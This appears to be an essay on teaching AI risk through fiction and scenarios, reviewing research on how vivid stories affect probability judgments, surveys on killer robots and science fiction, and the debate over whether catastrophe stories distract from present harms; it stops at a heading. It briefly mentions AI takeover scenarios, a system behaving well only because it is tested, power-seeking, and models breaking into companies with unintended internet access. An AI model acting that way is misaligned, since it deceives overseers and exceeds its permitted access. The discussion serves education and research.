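In an experiment described in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), 83 people estimated the chances of various kinds of weather, alone and in combination. They broke the conjunction rule in 49 per cent of 996 answers. *Surprisingly Rational* attributes this to random noise in people's judgments. If the chance of rain is 20 per cent and the chance of rain and cold is 19, someone whose guesses vary by a few points will often rate the combination higher, even without a story to mislead them. Noise probably explains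 many such errors. But if it was equally large in both Istanbul groups, it shouldn't have made one group's average three times the other's.

Just imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups didn't differ in the season record they predicted.

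In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined result gave the same answers as those who only imagined it. Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. This should concern teachers who run the Black Mirror Writers Room, where a group can spend over an hour imagining one bad future.

All of these experiments used a sentence or two, or a short imagination exercise. A scenario as long as *AI 2027* contains far more detail, which could make the distortion worse, but it also contains evidence, which could give readers a good reason to change their minds. The experiments measured only judgments of probability, and fiction might change people's fears or policy views without changing those judgments.

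### What people fail to picture

The best reply to the objection is that people also misjudge risks when they have no story. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo showed hospitality managers a diagram of the possible causes of a failure. The researchers had removed six of the twelve causes from one part of the diagram and left a category for "all other" causes. The managers should have assigned the missing causes' probability to that category, but they assigned very little of it there. They seem to have forgotten the causes they couldn't see.

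Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by thinking up scenarios tend to rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose a laboratory has twenty safeguards, all of which have to work, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 64 per cent, but someone who imagines a few failures and finds each improbable will feel much safer than they should.

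Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in an essay on cognitive biases. People tend to assume that future hazards will be no worse than those they have experienced. For example, once they have stopped small floods, they build on the flood plain. Humanity has never experienced its own extinction, so people may underestimate the risk of extinction too.

Whether a story improves someone's judgment depends on what they believed beforehand. *AI 2027* may make a student's probability estimates more accurate if they had never considered that spies might steal an AI model, but less accurate if they already read about AI takeovers often. Each story makes only its own scenario easier to picture, so there is good reason to use several.

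People also often estimate ranges that are too narrow. A range they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer typically does so only about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008). Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, suggests using another bias to counteract this one. A vivid scenario makes an extreme outcome seem more likely than it is, so scenarios that point in different directions might get people to take a wider range of outcomes seriously.

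Schoemaker's own experiments supported this. MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). But the experiments had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just from reconsidering the question.

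Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people no scenario, one or two before asking them to make forecasts for the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

Phadnis and colleagues tested experts evaluating transport projects such as highways and ports. In one workshop, the experts changed nearly 70 per cent of their judgments after seeing several scenarios, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. After working with a single scenario, they favoured a project more if it was useful in that scenario and less if it wasn't. That is sensible if the scenario taught them something about the project, but worrying if they forgot that it is only one possible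 future.

Scenarios can make forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, had 68 business students forecast demand for phones and tablets from graphs of past sales. Students who also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario were off by about 24 units on average, compared with 17 for those who saw only the graphs, and they were just as overconfident. They seem to have trusted whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. A class could easily do the same with AI, believing a scenario of fast progress after an impressive model release and one of slow progress after a disappointing release.

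So teachers can't rely on a second scenario to cancel out the effects of the first. A second scenario is still worth assigning, because students who compare the two have to explain why one future would happen rather than the other. But somebody should check how it affects their estimates of probability.

### Adding an underwriter

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose having some people invent catastrophes and others estimate how likely and how costly they are. They base this on an exercise that the American government sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb explodes at a specified street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive material over the city, and each insurer has to estimate its losses. Insurers can do this even though no such attack has ever happened.

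For AI, an organisation would write a detailed account of a catastrophe and send it to a group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. They would estimate the probability of the event over some period and the losses if it happened, taking real incidents into account. The organisation would combine these figures into an overall estimate of the risk, publish it with the story, then repeat the process with another story.

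The mathematics comes from insurance. In the simplest version, total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average yearly loss is the number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each.

Suppose analysts know of one type of accident that happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion, an average of $200 million a year. A story then alerts them to another type, which the underwriters expect once in 1,000 years at a cost of $1 trillion. That adds $1 billion a year, so the analysts had been missing five-sixths of the expected loss. If the underwriters instead expect it once in 100,000 years, it adds only $10 million a year. The same procedure can therefore correct complacency or calm people down, as Carpenter and colleagues intend.

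One classification divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those imagined but not yet seen, and those that have happened. Each new story moves an event from the first group to the second. Without stories, analysts would learn about an event only when it happened, too late to prepare for it.

The model depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that events move in only one direction, so nobody ever forgets a catastrophe that someone has imagined or observed. It also assumes that each story contains all the information underwriters need, which is optimistic for a system like Agent-4 that nobody has built. The average loss has to be finite, too. That is reasonable for a bombing, but the size of the loss from human extinction depends on ethical questions, such as how much future generations matter, that underwriters have no special ability to settle. The simplest version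 also treats losses as independent, whereas a single flaw in a widely used AI model could cause many accidents at once.

Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to include many causes of the disaster and many actions that could have prevented it. This detail is useful to anyone trying to prevent the disaster, but it invites the conjunction fallacy, because each added detail makes a story less probable and often more convincing. The chance of a bomb at that corner in Atlanta on that Tuesday is practically zero. The relevant probability is that of any event of roughly that kind, and somebody has to decide how broad the kind is. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that how much of the detail an underwriter needs is an open question.

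They do recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, so that the people judging a story have no stake in it. That should help, but it may not be enough, since the Istanbul forecasters misjudged the scenario about Poland even though they hadn't written it. It might work better to have some underwriters estimate the chance of the outcome before they see any story, then compare their estimates with those of colleagues who have read one.

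### Measuring the effect in class

A teacher can do something similar with a class. The procedure below follows the order used by Phadnis and colleagues, who tested their experts before any scenario, after one scenario, and after several.

1. Before reading anything, each student privately estimates the chance that an AI company will lose control of one of its systems by the end of 2030. Later in the same questionnaire, they estimate the chance that this will happen after spies have stolen an AI model. They also give a 90 per cent range for something they can check in a year, such as METR's time horizon for the best model.
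2. The teacher randomly divides the class. One half reads the race ending of *AI 2027*, and the other reads a scenario in which AI spreads slowly, as electricity did.
3. Everyone answers the same questions again before any discussion.
4. The halves exchange scenarios and answer a third time.
5. Students write down a reason for each estimate that changed.

The teacher needs two scenarios that can't both come true. The two endings of *AI 2027* qualify, but they are a poor choice because they share a history up to October 2027, so a student could read both and never question how fast AI improves. The teacher can base the slow scenario on the essay the Harvard course assigns about AI as a normal technology, and should make it about as long and vivid as the other.

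The estimates in step 3 are important because a second scenario can change how people judge the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people who had also seen an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts for the original one. If the class gave estimates only at the end, the teacher couldn't separate this effect from the effect of each scenario by itself.

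The wording of the range question matters too. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people for extreme outcomes that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". "Probable" and "plausible" produced similar answers, while "surprising" produced more extreme ones. So a teacher could ask for surprisingly low and surprisingly high values before asking for the 90 per cent range.

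Any student who gave theft followed by loss of control a higher probability than loss of control has broken the conjunction rule, and can see the error in their own written answers. An estimate that rises after reading a scenario isn't necessarily a mistake. The student may have learned something if their reason is a fact or argument that would hold without the story, such as a measurement of how much AI speeds up research. If their only reason is that they can now picture the event, they should probably move most of the way back to their first estimate.

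With fifteen students in each half, a difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so a teacher should combine several years' results before drawing conclusions about a scenario. The ranges are easier to score, because after a year the teacher can look up the answer and count how many ranges contained it. A bad score on a single question might be bad luck, but if only half of the 90 per cent ranges contain the answer across a dozen questions, the class was overconfident. The teacher can also compare the ranges from before and after the reading to see whether the scenarios helped.

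## Killer robots and the evidence on what fiction does to beliefs about technology

A vivid story can make an event seem more likely, but it can also frighten or amuse people without changing how likely they think the event is. Studying a real danger that people constantly discuss through films can help show whether fiction alarms people about a technology or makes them dismiss its dangers. The best-studied example is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Diplomats discuss them at the United Nations, campaigners want a treaty banning them, and *The Terminator* keeps coming up in the debate.

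Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, is struck by how much the Terminator films influence the debate, and wonders whether people would fear these weapons if James Cameron had never made the films (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018). His question can't be tested now. According to the political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, experts and other citizens alike turn to fictional comparisons when a danger comes from a new technology because history offers few real ones.

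### Campaigners and the Terminator

Critics have accused the campaign of exploiting these films. In 2013, shortly before the campaign launched, Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify a complicated subject. Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, later examined this charge. ITIF (2016), an American technology policy think tank, made a similar complaint about AI in general, linking the fear of losing control of AI to a paranoia about evil machines that has run through popular culture for more than 200 years. It told policymakers not to learn about technology from films.

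Campaigners against killer robots borrowed from science fiction. Human Rights Watch subtitled its 2012 report "The Case against Killer Robots", and in 2014 the campaign's website carried a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Political scientist Charli Carpenter cites both in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and observed key campaign events because scholars had often asserted a link between popular culture and policy but rarely watched policy being made.

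Carpenter writes in her blog posts that conversations with people in the campaign suggested they chose the name "killer robots" mainly to interest journalists, and she thinks it worked. *Friday Nerd Blegging* attributes most of the science fiction imagery to the media and independent bloggers. She also suggests that jokes about robots help specialists who disagree sharply to stay on good terms. An official who laughs at a Terminator reference may therefore still take the weapons seriously.

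Other people feared that the imagery would backfire. One reader of Carpenter's blog argued that "killer robots" sounded like a comic book and would help opponents belittle the issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has had a related problem with the pictures editors choose. Emilia Javorsky of the institute said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

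*Slaughterbots*, a short film that academics and activists released in November 2017, imagines tiny drones that find people by their faces and kill them. The drones do exactly what the people who launched them want rather than rebelling, so a viewer can't dismiss the film by saying that machines will never want to kill anyone. The World Economic Forum's *Science fiction could save us from bad technology* (2019) reports that the film attracted more than three million views, helped start a public debate and put pressure on diplomats at the UN, though the view count doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

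### Does the name frighten people?

McNeal's accusation makes sense only if the phrase "killer robots" frightens people more than "autonomous weapons" does. Carpenter tested this in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 American citizens. In one question, half of the respondents read dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". In another question, about banning the weapons, half read "autonomous weapons" and half read "killer robots".

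The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons either way, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and most supported the idea of a campaign for a ban. In her post for Duck of Minerva, Carpenter concludes that the campaign was channelling a fear people already had. She told the worried reader that she had tested whether the name would frighten people or make them laugh, and had found little sign of either.

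This is good evidence against a large effect. But with 500 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. The name might also have frightened some people and amused others, leaving the average unchanged.

A name is also a very small piece of fiction, and Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, did change people's answers by giving them more context. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), his reply to Carpenter's criticism, he says that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Carpenter had objected there that all his hypothetical situations favoured the weapons. If she had described weapons that turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians, she wrote, he would have been the first to complain.

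She is right that his results don't show what the public thinks when nobody has given it a reason to approve. But both accept that an invented situation can shift opinion when it supplies a reason. *AI 2027* supplies reasons on nearly every page, so the finding that the label "killer robots" didn't change opinion is weak evidence about what a detailed scenario might do.

### Reminding people of the films

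The fullest study of science fiction and autonomous weapons appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe its method on Good Authority, a political science site. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans reported which films and franchises they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half did this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had the films in mind when they answered, and the other half did it afterwards.

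Young and Carpenter made three comparisons:

1. **The label.** Calling the weapons "killer robots" again made no difference, even after they adjusted for other influences on people's attitudes. This may not be an independent confirmation of the first label test, since they describe it as following up an earlier exploratory analysis.
2. **The reminder.** People who answered the film questions first were not significantly more or less opposed to the weapons.
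3. **Viewing habits.** People who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more opposed than others, and more strongly so if they had answered the film questions first. This was true only of the most dedicated fans.

The first two comparisons are experiments, because Young and Carpenter randomly assigned people to versions, but the link with viewing is a correlation. Years of watching robots kill people may have turned fans against autonomous weapons, or people who already distrust powerful machines may enjoy films that show such machines as dangerous.

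The extra opposition among fans who had just thought about the films is harder to explain away, because the order of the questions was random. It is also plausible, since someone who has seen only two such films has little to be reminded of. Still, the finding comes from a small group within one survey, and such findings often fail to replicate.

If the result holds, it counts against the dismissal objection. These fans knew very well that killer robots come from films, but thinking about the films still made them more opposed to the real weapons, and they apparently didn't dismiss the whole subject as make-believe.

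The study can't settle Scharre's question. A list of film titles is a mild treatment compared with two hours of *The Terminator*, and if the films had already influenced everyone by 1995, a reminder decades later wouldn't reveal it. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. This is some evidence that films aren't the main cause of those views, although people often misjudge where their opinions came from.

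Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose these weapons mostly because of "legitimate fears". Their survey supports the claim that the campaign's language didn't create the opposition. But it can't show that the fears are legitimate, because that depends on what the weapons would do.

### Experiments with films, pictures and dystopias

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 German students to watch one of two full-length films. One was *Robot & Frank*, a comedy about a robot carer that helps an old thief commit burglaries. The other was *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of about the same length and quality in which journalists investigate a man who says he is building a time machine. The two groups found their films about equally absorbing. After watching, the students rated statements about robots that care for the elderly on a five-point scale.

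Those who had watched *Robot & Frank* said they had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do, by a full point. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use one or get one for a relative, a difference that could easily be chance. An online survey about two weeks later gave nearly the same differences, 0.97 points for clarity and 0.12 for willingness.

So the film changed what students thought they understood, and the change lasted. It may not have changed their willingness to use the robots, but with so few students, the true effect could have been anything from a drop of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, those with a clearer idea felt more connected to them, and those who felt connected were more willing to use them. The experiment tested only the film's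 effect on how clear that idea was. The other links are correlations, which may have arisen because students who already liked gadgets scored high on clarity, connection and willingness.

The effect on clarity is both encouraging and worrying for teachers. The students rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether it was correct. The robot in the film can hold a conversation, cook, and plan a burglary, far more than any robot on sale at the time could do. A film can give someone a clear picture of a machine that doesn't exist, and the picture of Skynet, the AI that turns hostile at 2:14 a.m., is even clearer.

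Readers may be less likely to absorb false claims from a story with a strange setting. Appel and colleagues describe research by Rapp and others in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less often when the story was fantastic than when it had an everyday setting. On this evidence, students might be more likely to absorb a false claim from *AI 2027*, with its committees and newspaper leaks, than from a story set on a distant planet.

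The text that accompanies a fictional image also matters. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, describe an earlier experiment in which some people saw pictures of menacing AIs such as Skynet and others saw friendly helper robots. They also read text presenting AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box, a danger that can't be contained once released. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing pictures with the Pandora's box text, and highest among those who got the friendly pictures with the hopeful text. This supports the alarm objection better than the label tests do, but the pictures alone didn't produce the result.

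*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on a different effect, that of dystopian stories on political attitudes. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Commentators often worry that such stories make people cynical about politics, but the experiments found no evidence that they reduced people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it.

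This result doesn't follow from either the alarm objection or the dismissal objection. Someone may finish a dystopia no more afraid than before and still have learned that decent people resort to violence when the authorities have failed. The experiments weren't about AI, and saying that violence can be justified is very different from committing it. Even so, the heroes of *Terminator 2* try to prevent a war by targeting the engineer whose work will make it possible. A teacher who shows the film to future engineers should discuss whether that was right and what else the heroes could have done.

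### Following viewers for six months

The best survey evidence on science fiction and AI comes from the same article by Brewer and colleagues. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again that autumn. People said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology with friends, family or colleagues. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging each person's answers to three questions, about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

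The survey first asked what came to mind when people thought of AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet. Another 13 per cent gave a warning, such as a takeover, surveillance or lost jobs. People who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to give a warning, and people who mentioned a fictional AI were no less supportive of real AI than everyone else.

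Nor did viewing predict whether someone's support for AI rose or fell over the following six months. But viewing did matter in combination with other habits, as these predicted scores for the second survey show:

| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
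| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Among people who kept up with technology news, science fiction fans were more supportive of AI than non-fans. Brewer and colleagues note that news about AI was mostly positive at the time, and suggest that this coverage may have made the friendly robots in films seem realistic and the murderous ones exaggerated. If so, the pattern may depend on the news, and a fan who follows today's coverage of AI models breaking into companies' systems might draw the opposite conclusion.

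Fans who often talked about technology were much less supportive than fans who didn't. Perhaps frightening films are more fun to talk about, and each conversation makes them seem more relevant. This is only a guess, and the survey can't rule out that worried people start more conversations.

Both patterns are easy to exaggerate because the table compares people at the extremes of each habit, and most people are somewhere in between. Together, the combinations raised the share of differences in support that the survey could explain from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent. Brewer and colleagues followed people over time, which gives stronger evidence than a single survey, but they didn't assign anyone to watch science fiction, so these are still correlations.

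### Sixty students in Budapest

Surveys like this one measure whether people support AI, so they are poor at detecting dismissal. Someone can oppose killer robots in a survey while privately believing that they will never exist. Interviews are better at revealing this attitude.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, after the release of ChatGPT. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

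Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. One answered the question about a bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" Another, who had never seen *The Terminator*, said, "even I am influenced by it". Eight students said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people why they fear a technology.

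The students' good futures were much less developed. They involved smart homes, robots that wash the dishes and better healthcare, in a society otherwise much like today's. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories to draw on. Casey Fiesler's students had similar trouble plotting hopeful episodes after their *Black Mirror* ones.

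But most students didn't expect the bad futures to happen as the films show them. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it completely unrealistic. Students usually thought that films start from a real problem and exaggerate it. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to the gloom. Many thought anything like a robot takeover was 100 or 200 years away.

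Putting the danger far in the future is a mild form of dismissal, because a student who says that machines might take over in two centuries accepts the danger in principle but has no reason to act on it. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. Their interviews are consistent with this idea but can't confirm it. The students might have chosen the same distant dates even if they had never heard of The Matrix, because the AI they knew seemed unimpressive. Some of those interviewed after ChatGPT's release thought its progress made the films look more plausible, while others thought that using it had exposed the films' exaggerations.

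### Which objection does the evidence support?

The studies differ in what the researchers assigned at random, and therefore in what they can show about causes.

| Study | Assigned at random | Signs of alarm | Signs of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's label test | Wording | None | None |
| Young and Carpenter | Wording and order of questions | Only among dedicated fans | None |
| Appel and colleagues | Film | None, but the robot was likeable | Not measured |
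| Pictures and text, in Brewer and colleagues | Pictures and text | Yes, when both were menacing | Not measured |
| Jones and Paris | Dystopian stories | More willingness to justify violence | No loss of political trust |
| Survey by Brewer and colleagues | Nothing | Only among fans who often discuss technology | Not measured |
| Vicsek and Pinter | Nothing | Bad futures easier to imagine, but rarely expected | Many put them a century or more away |

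The alarm objection is poorly supported as a claim about the general public. Neither the name "killer robots" nor a reminder of the films made Americans more hostile to autonomous weapons, and people who watch a lot of science fiction are not, on the whole, more hostile to AI. The objection is more plausible for dedicated fans, and for frightening images that come with a frightening explanation. But a frightening explanation can increase fear without any fiction. In a study described by the University of Zurich, texts about existential threats from AI increased people's fear of those threats.

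None of these studies could test whether people's fear is greater than the evidence warrants. ITIF assumed that it was in 2016, when it said there was no evidence that AI was anywhere near as sophisticated as in the movies. That claim would need revising in 2026, because AI models have broken into real companies during tests. Those models were nothing like Skynet, but a person could worry about what such systems might do next without being influenced by films.

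Opponents of regulation sometimes extend the alarm objection by arguing that lawmakers should discount public support for pausing or licensing advanced AI, because decades of films have biased people against it. The studies above are weak evidence for this, since they don't show that films have made the public as a whole more hostile to AI, let alone by how much. Among people who follow technology news, regular viewers of science fiction were more supportive of AI, so a lawmaker who discounts some fans' fears should also discount other fans' enthusiasm. It would be simpler to judge the arguments for a pause or a licence on their merits.

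The dismissal objection has been tested less. The label experiments count against a strong version of it, because a name that many people associate with comic books didn't weaken opposition to the weapons. The evidence from fans also counts against it. However, a person can think it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill without making any prediction, whereas taking catastrophic AI risk seriously means believing that a catastrophe could happen. The best evidence that fiction might interfere with that belief comes from the students who put such a catastrophe two centuries away, and it is only suggestive.

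None of these studies told people that a warning about AI was "science fiction" and then checked whether they believed it less. A researcher could test this cheaply. Everyone would read the same short explanation of how a company might lose control of an AI system. One group would see only the text, another would see it with a picture of the Terminator, and a third would also read that a critic had called it science fiction. All three would then estimate the chance of such a loss of control within ten years and say how much the government should spend on preventing it. Both questions matter because a picture might raise people's interest in the subject while lowering their estimate of the danger.

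### From voters to students

None of these studies focused on computing students. The American samples represent adults in general, Appel and colleagues recruited students from introductory social science classes, and Vicsek and Pinter excluded anyone with technical training. Computing students know more about how AI works, which could make them quicker to dismiss a film or to see which parts are realistic.

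Students may also be more likely than the general public to be science fiction fans, particularly in an optional course like the original one at Kentucky. For such a class, the results for dedicated fans would be more relevant than the reassuring averages for the whole public. A compulsory course would probably have a more typical mix of students.

The other big difference is the teaching. A survey respondent spends a few minutes with a phrase or a list of films, while a student may spend a week on one story, defend an interpretation of it and hear others disagree. The surveys can't show whether this makes the story more or less persuasive. Two of the findings suggest that what students read and say alongside the story matters. Support for AI was lowest when both the pictures and the text were menacing, and fans' attitudes differed depending on whether they followed the news or mostly talked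 about technology with people they knew.

Given the finding about conversation, students who watch *Terminator 2* and then just swap favourite scenes may well end up more frightened without having learned anything about AI. It would be better for the teacher to give them something to check the film against, such as Anthropic's assessment of how its models behaved in the break-ins. The class could then list what the film gets right and wrong about how such systems fail. The students who watched *Robot & Frank* still felt they understood care robots two weeks later, so the teacher should hold this discussion soon after the film, before a clear but mistaken picture becomes fixed.

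A teacher can check for dismissal by having students write down, before the film and again a few weeks later, the earliest year in which they think people might lose control of an AI system, and why. If a student answers 2200, the teacher can ask which step would take so long. If the student names a specific obstacle, such as that robots can't yet run the power stations AI depends on, the class can examine that argument. If the only reason is that losing control of AI sounds like a film, the answer is a small piece of evidence for the dismissal objection, and the class can look for a better reason.

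## Whether catastrophe stories draw attention away from present harms

Students can spend too many class hours on the risk of people losing control of AI, even if they come away with a sensible view of how likely it is. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition system had matched his driving licence photo to footage of a theft that someone else had committed. In 2023, police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after another false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the person in the footage wasn't visibly pregnant. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, like most of the known victims of such errors.

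In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna contrast these arrests with a US Senate forum in late 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers fantasy and call the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". Their complaint also applies to a teacher who has students estimate the chance of losing control of AI, since that is much the same question.

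The distraction objection usually combines three claims: that catastrophe stories serve AI companies, that they rest on weak premises, and that they take attention and time away from present harms. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, a well-argued story could still take up half the semester and leave less time for present harms.

### Do the stories serve AI companies?

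Bender and Hanna think a frightening story makes a product look impressive. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem agree that its arrival is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome. She and Hanna had argued in Scientific American in 2023 that companies' talk of existential risk misdirects regulators. In a passage of their book quoted by the design magazine Eye, they ask why people who worry about humanity's future aren't working to cut carbon emissions, and complain that these people are rushing to build larger models that use more energy.

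In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, also points to a commercial motive. He notes that leading AI companies often say that only firms with strong internal rules should be licensed to build human-level AI, a restriction that would keep out their competitors.

Even if all of this is true, the warnings could still be correct. A company that sells smoke alarms gains from stories about house fires, but the fires are a real danger. The accusation also doesn't fit some of the storytellers well. Hanna told KQED that *AI 2027*'s lead author works at OpenAI, but that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already quit over what he saw as the company's recklessness.

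Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning step by step. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate, and ask to regulate themselves.
3. Companies steer public discussion towards the future.
4. Politicians write laws for future AI.

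The argument then adds that if talk of catastrophe has these effects, it distracts people from real harms today. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that it causes the first effect, extra investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people worry. They add that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones, and that academics and civil society groups signed the best-known warning alongside the executives. One member of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that nobody has demonstrated the causal link, not that there isn't one.

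### How weak are the premises?

The most careful version of this claim comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that Harvard's AI safety students read alongside *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent estimate for nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can reveal what governments will decide in eight years.

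Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize the paperclip maximizer scenario. They imagine a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so a system that lacked common sense would fail long before it controlled any factories.

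This is a good reply to the simplest version of the story, but it works less well for a system that behaves well in tests because it is being tested, a possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an engineering problem. It also depends on people deciding how much access a system gets, but the models that broke into real companies in 2026 had internet access by mistake.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes that calling a risk speculative justifies giving it a lower priority. The asteroid example partly supports this objection, since astronomers kept measuring a speculative risk rather than ignoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, because they want more funding for research on several kinds of AI risk. They object to drastic policies that make sense only if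 the worst stories are true.

Grba's criticism is broader, and some of it is weaker. He complains that Nick Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. That is a fair criticism of any classroom story that starts with the superintelligence already built. Grba also sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But the instrumental convergence argument doesn't require domination to be the ultimate purpose, because power is useful for almost any goal.

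### Where the critics disagree

These critics disagree widely with one another. Bender and Hanna regard "AI" as a marketing term for unrelated products and want people to discard the whole framing of p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, as electricity did. In late 2025 they wrote a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. This agreement gives teachers a strong reason to spend some time on misalignment, because it comes partly from two of the best-known sceptics.

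Grba attacks the study of existential risk and the effective altruism movement, but not research on the safety of present AI systems. He is also harder on science fiction than the others are. He mentions the early article on the Kentucky course as a sign of the genre's influence. He accepts that fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but worries that its appeal gives certain ideas undeserved authority. He offers no evidence about how it affects students, and says that the influence of such speculation on education needs further study.

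Narayanan no longer believes that catastrophe stories draw attention away from present harms. "I was wrong about the distraction argument," he wrote in a comment quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He had changed his mind more than a year before he wrote the comment. He now thinks the argument fails for political campaigns as well as for individuals, since AI safety and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work, despite being reluctant to cooperate.

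Narayanan can consistently say this and still consider present harms more important. He and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than an AI takeover. This claim about priorities would be a reason to give present harms more class time even if catastrophe stories had never distracted anyone from them.

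### What Hoes and Gilardi found

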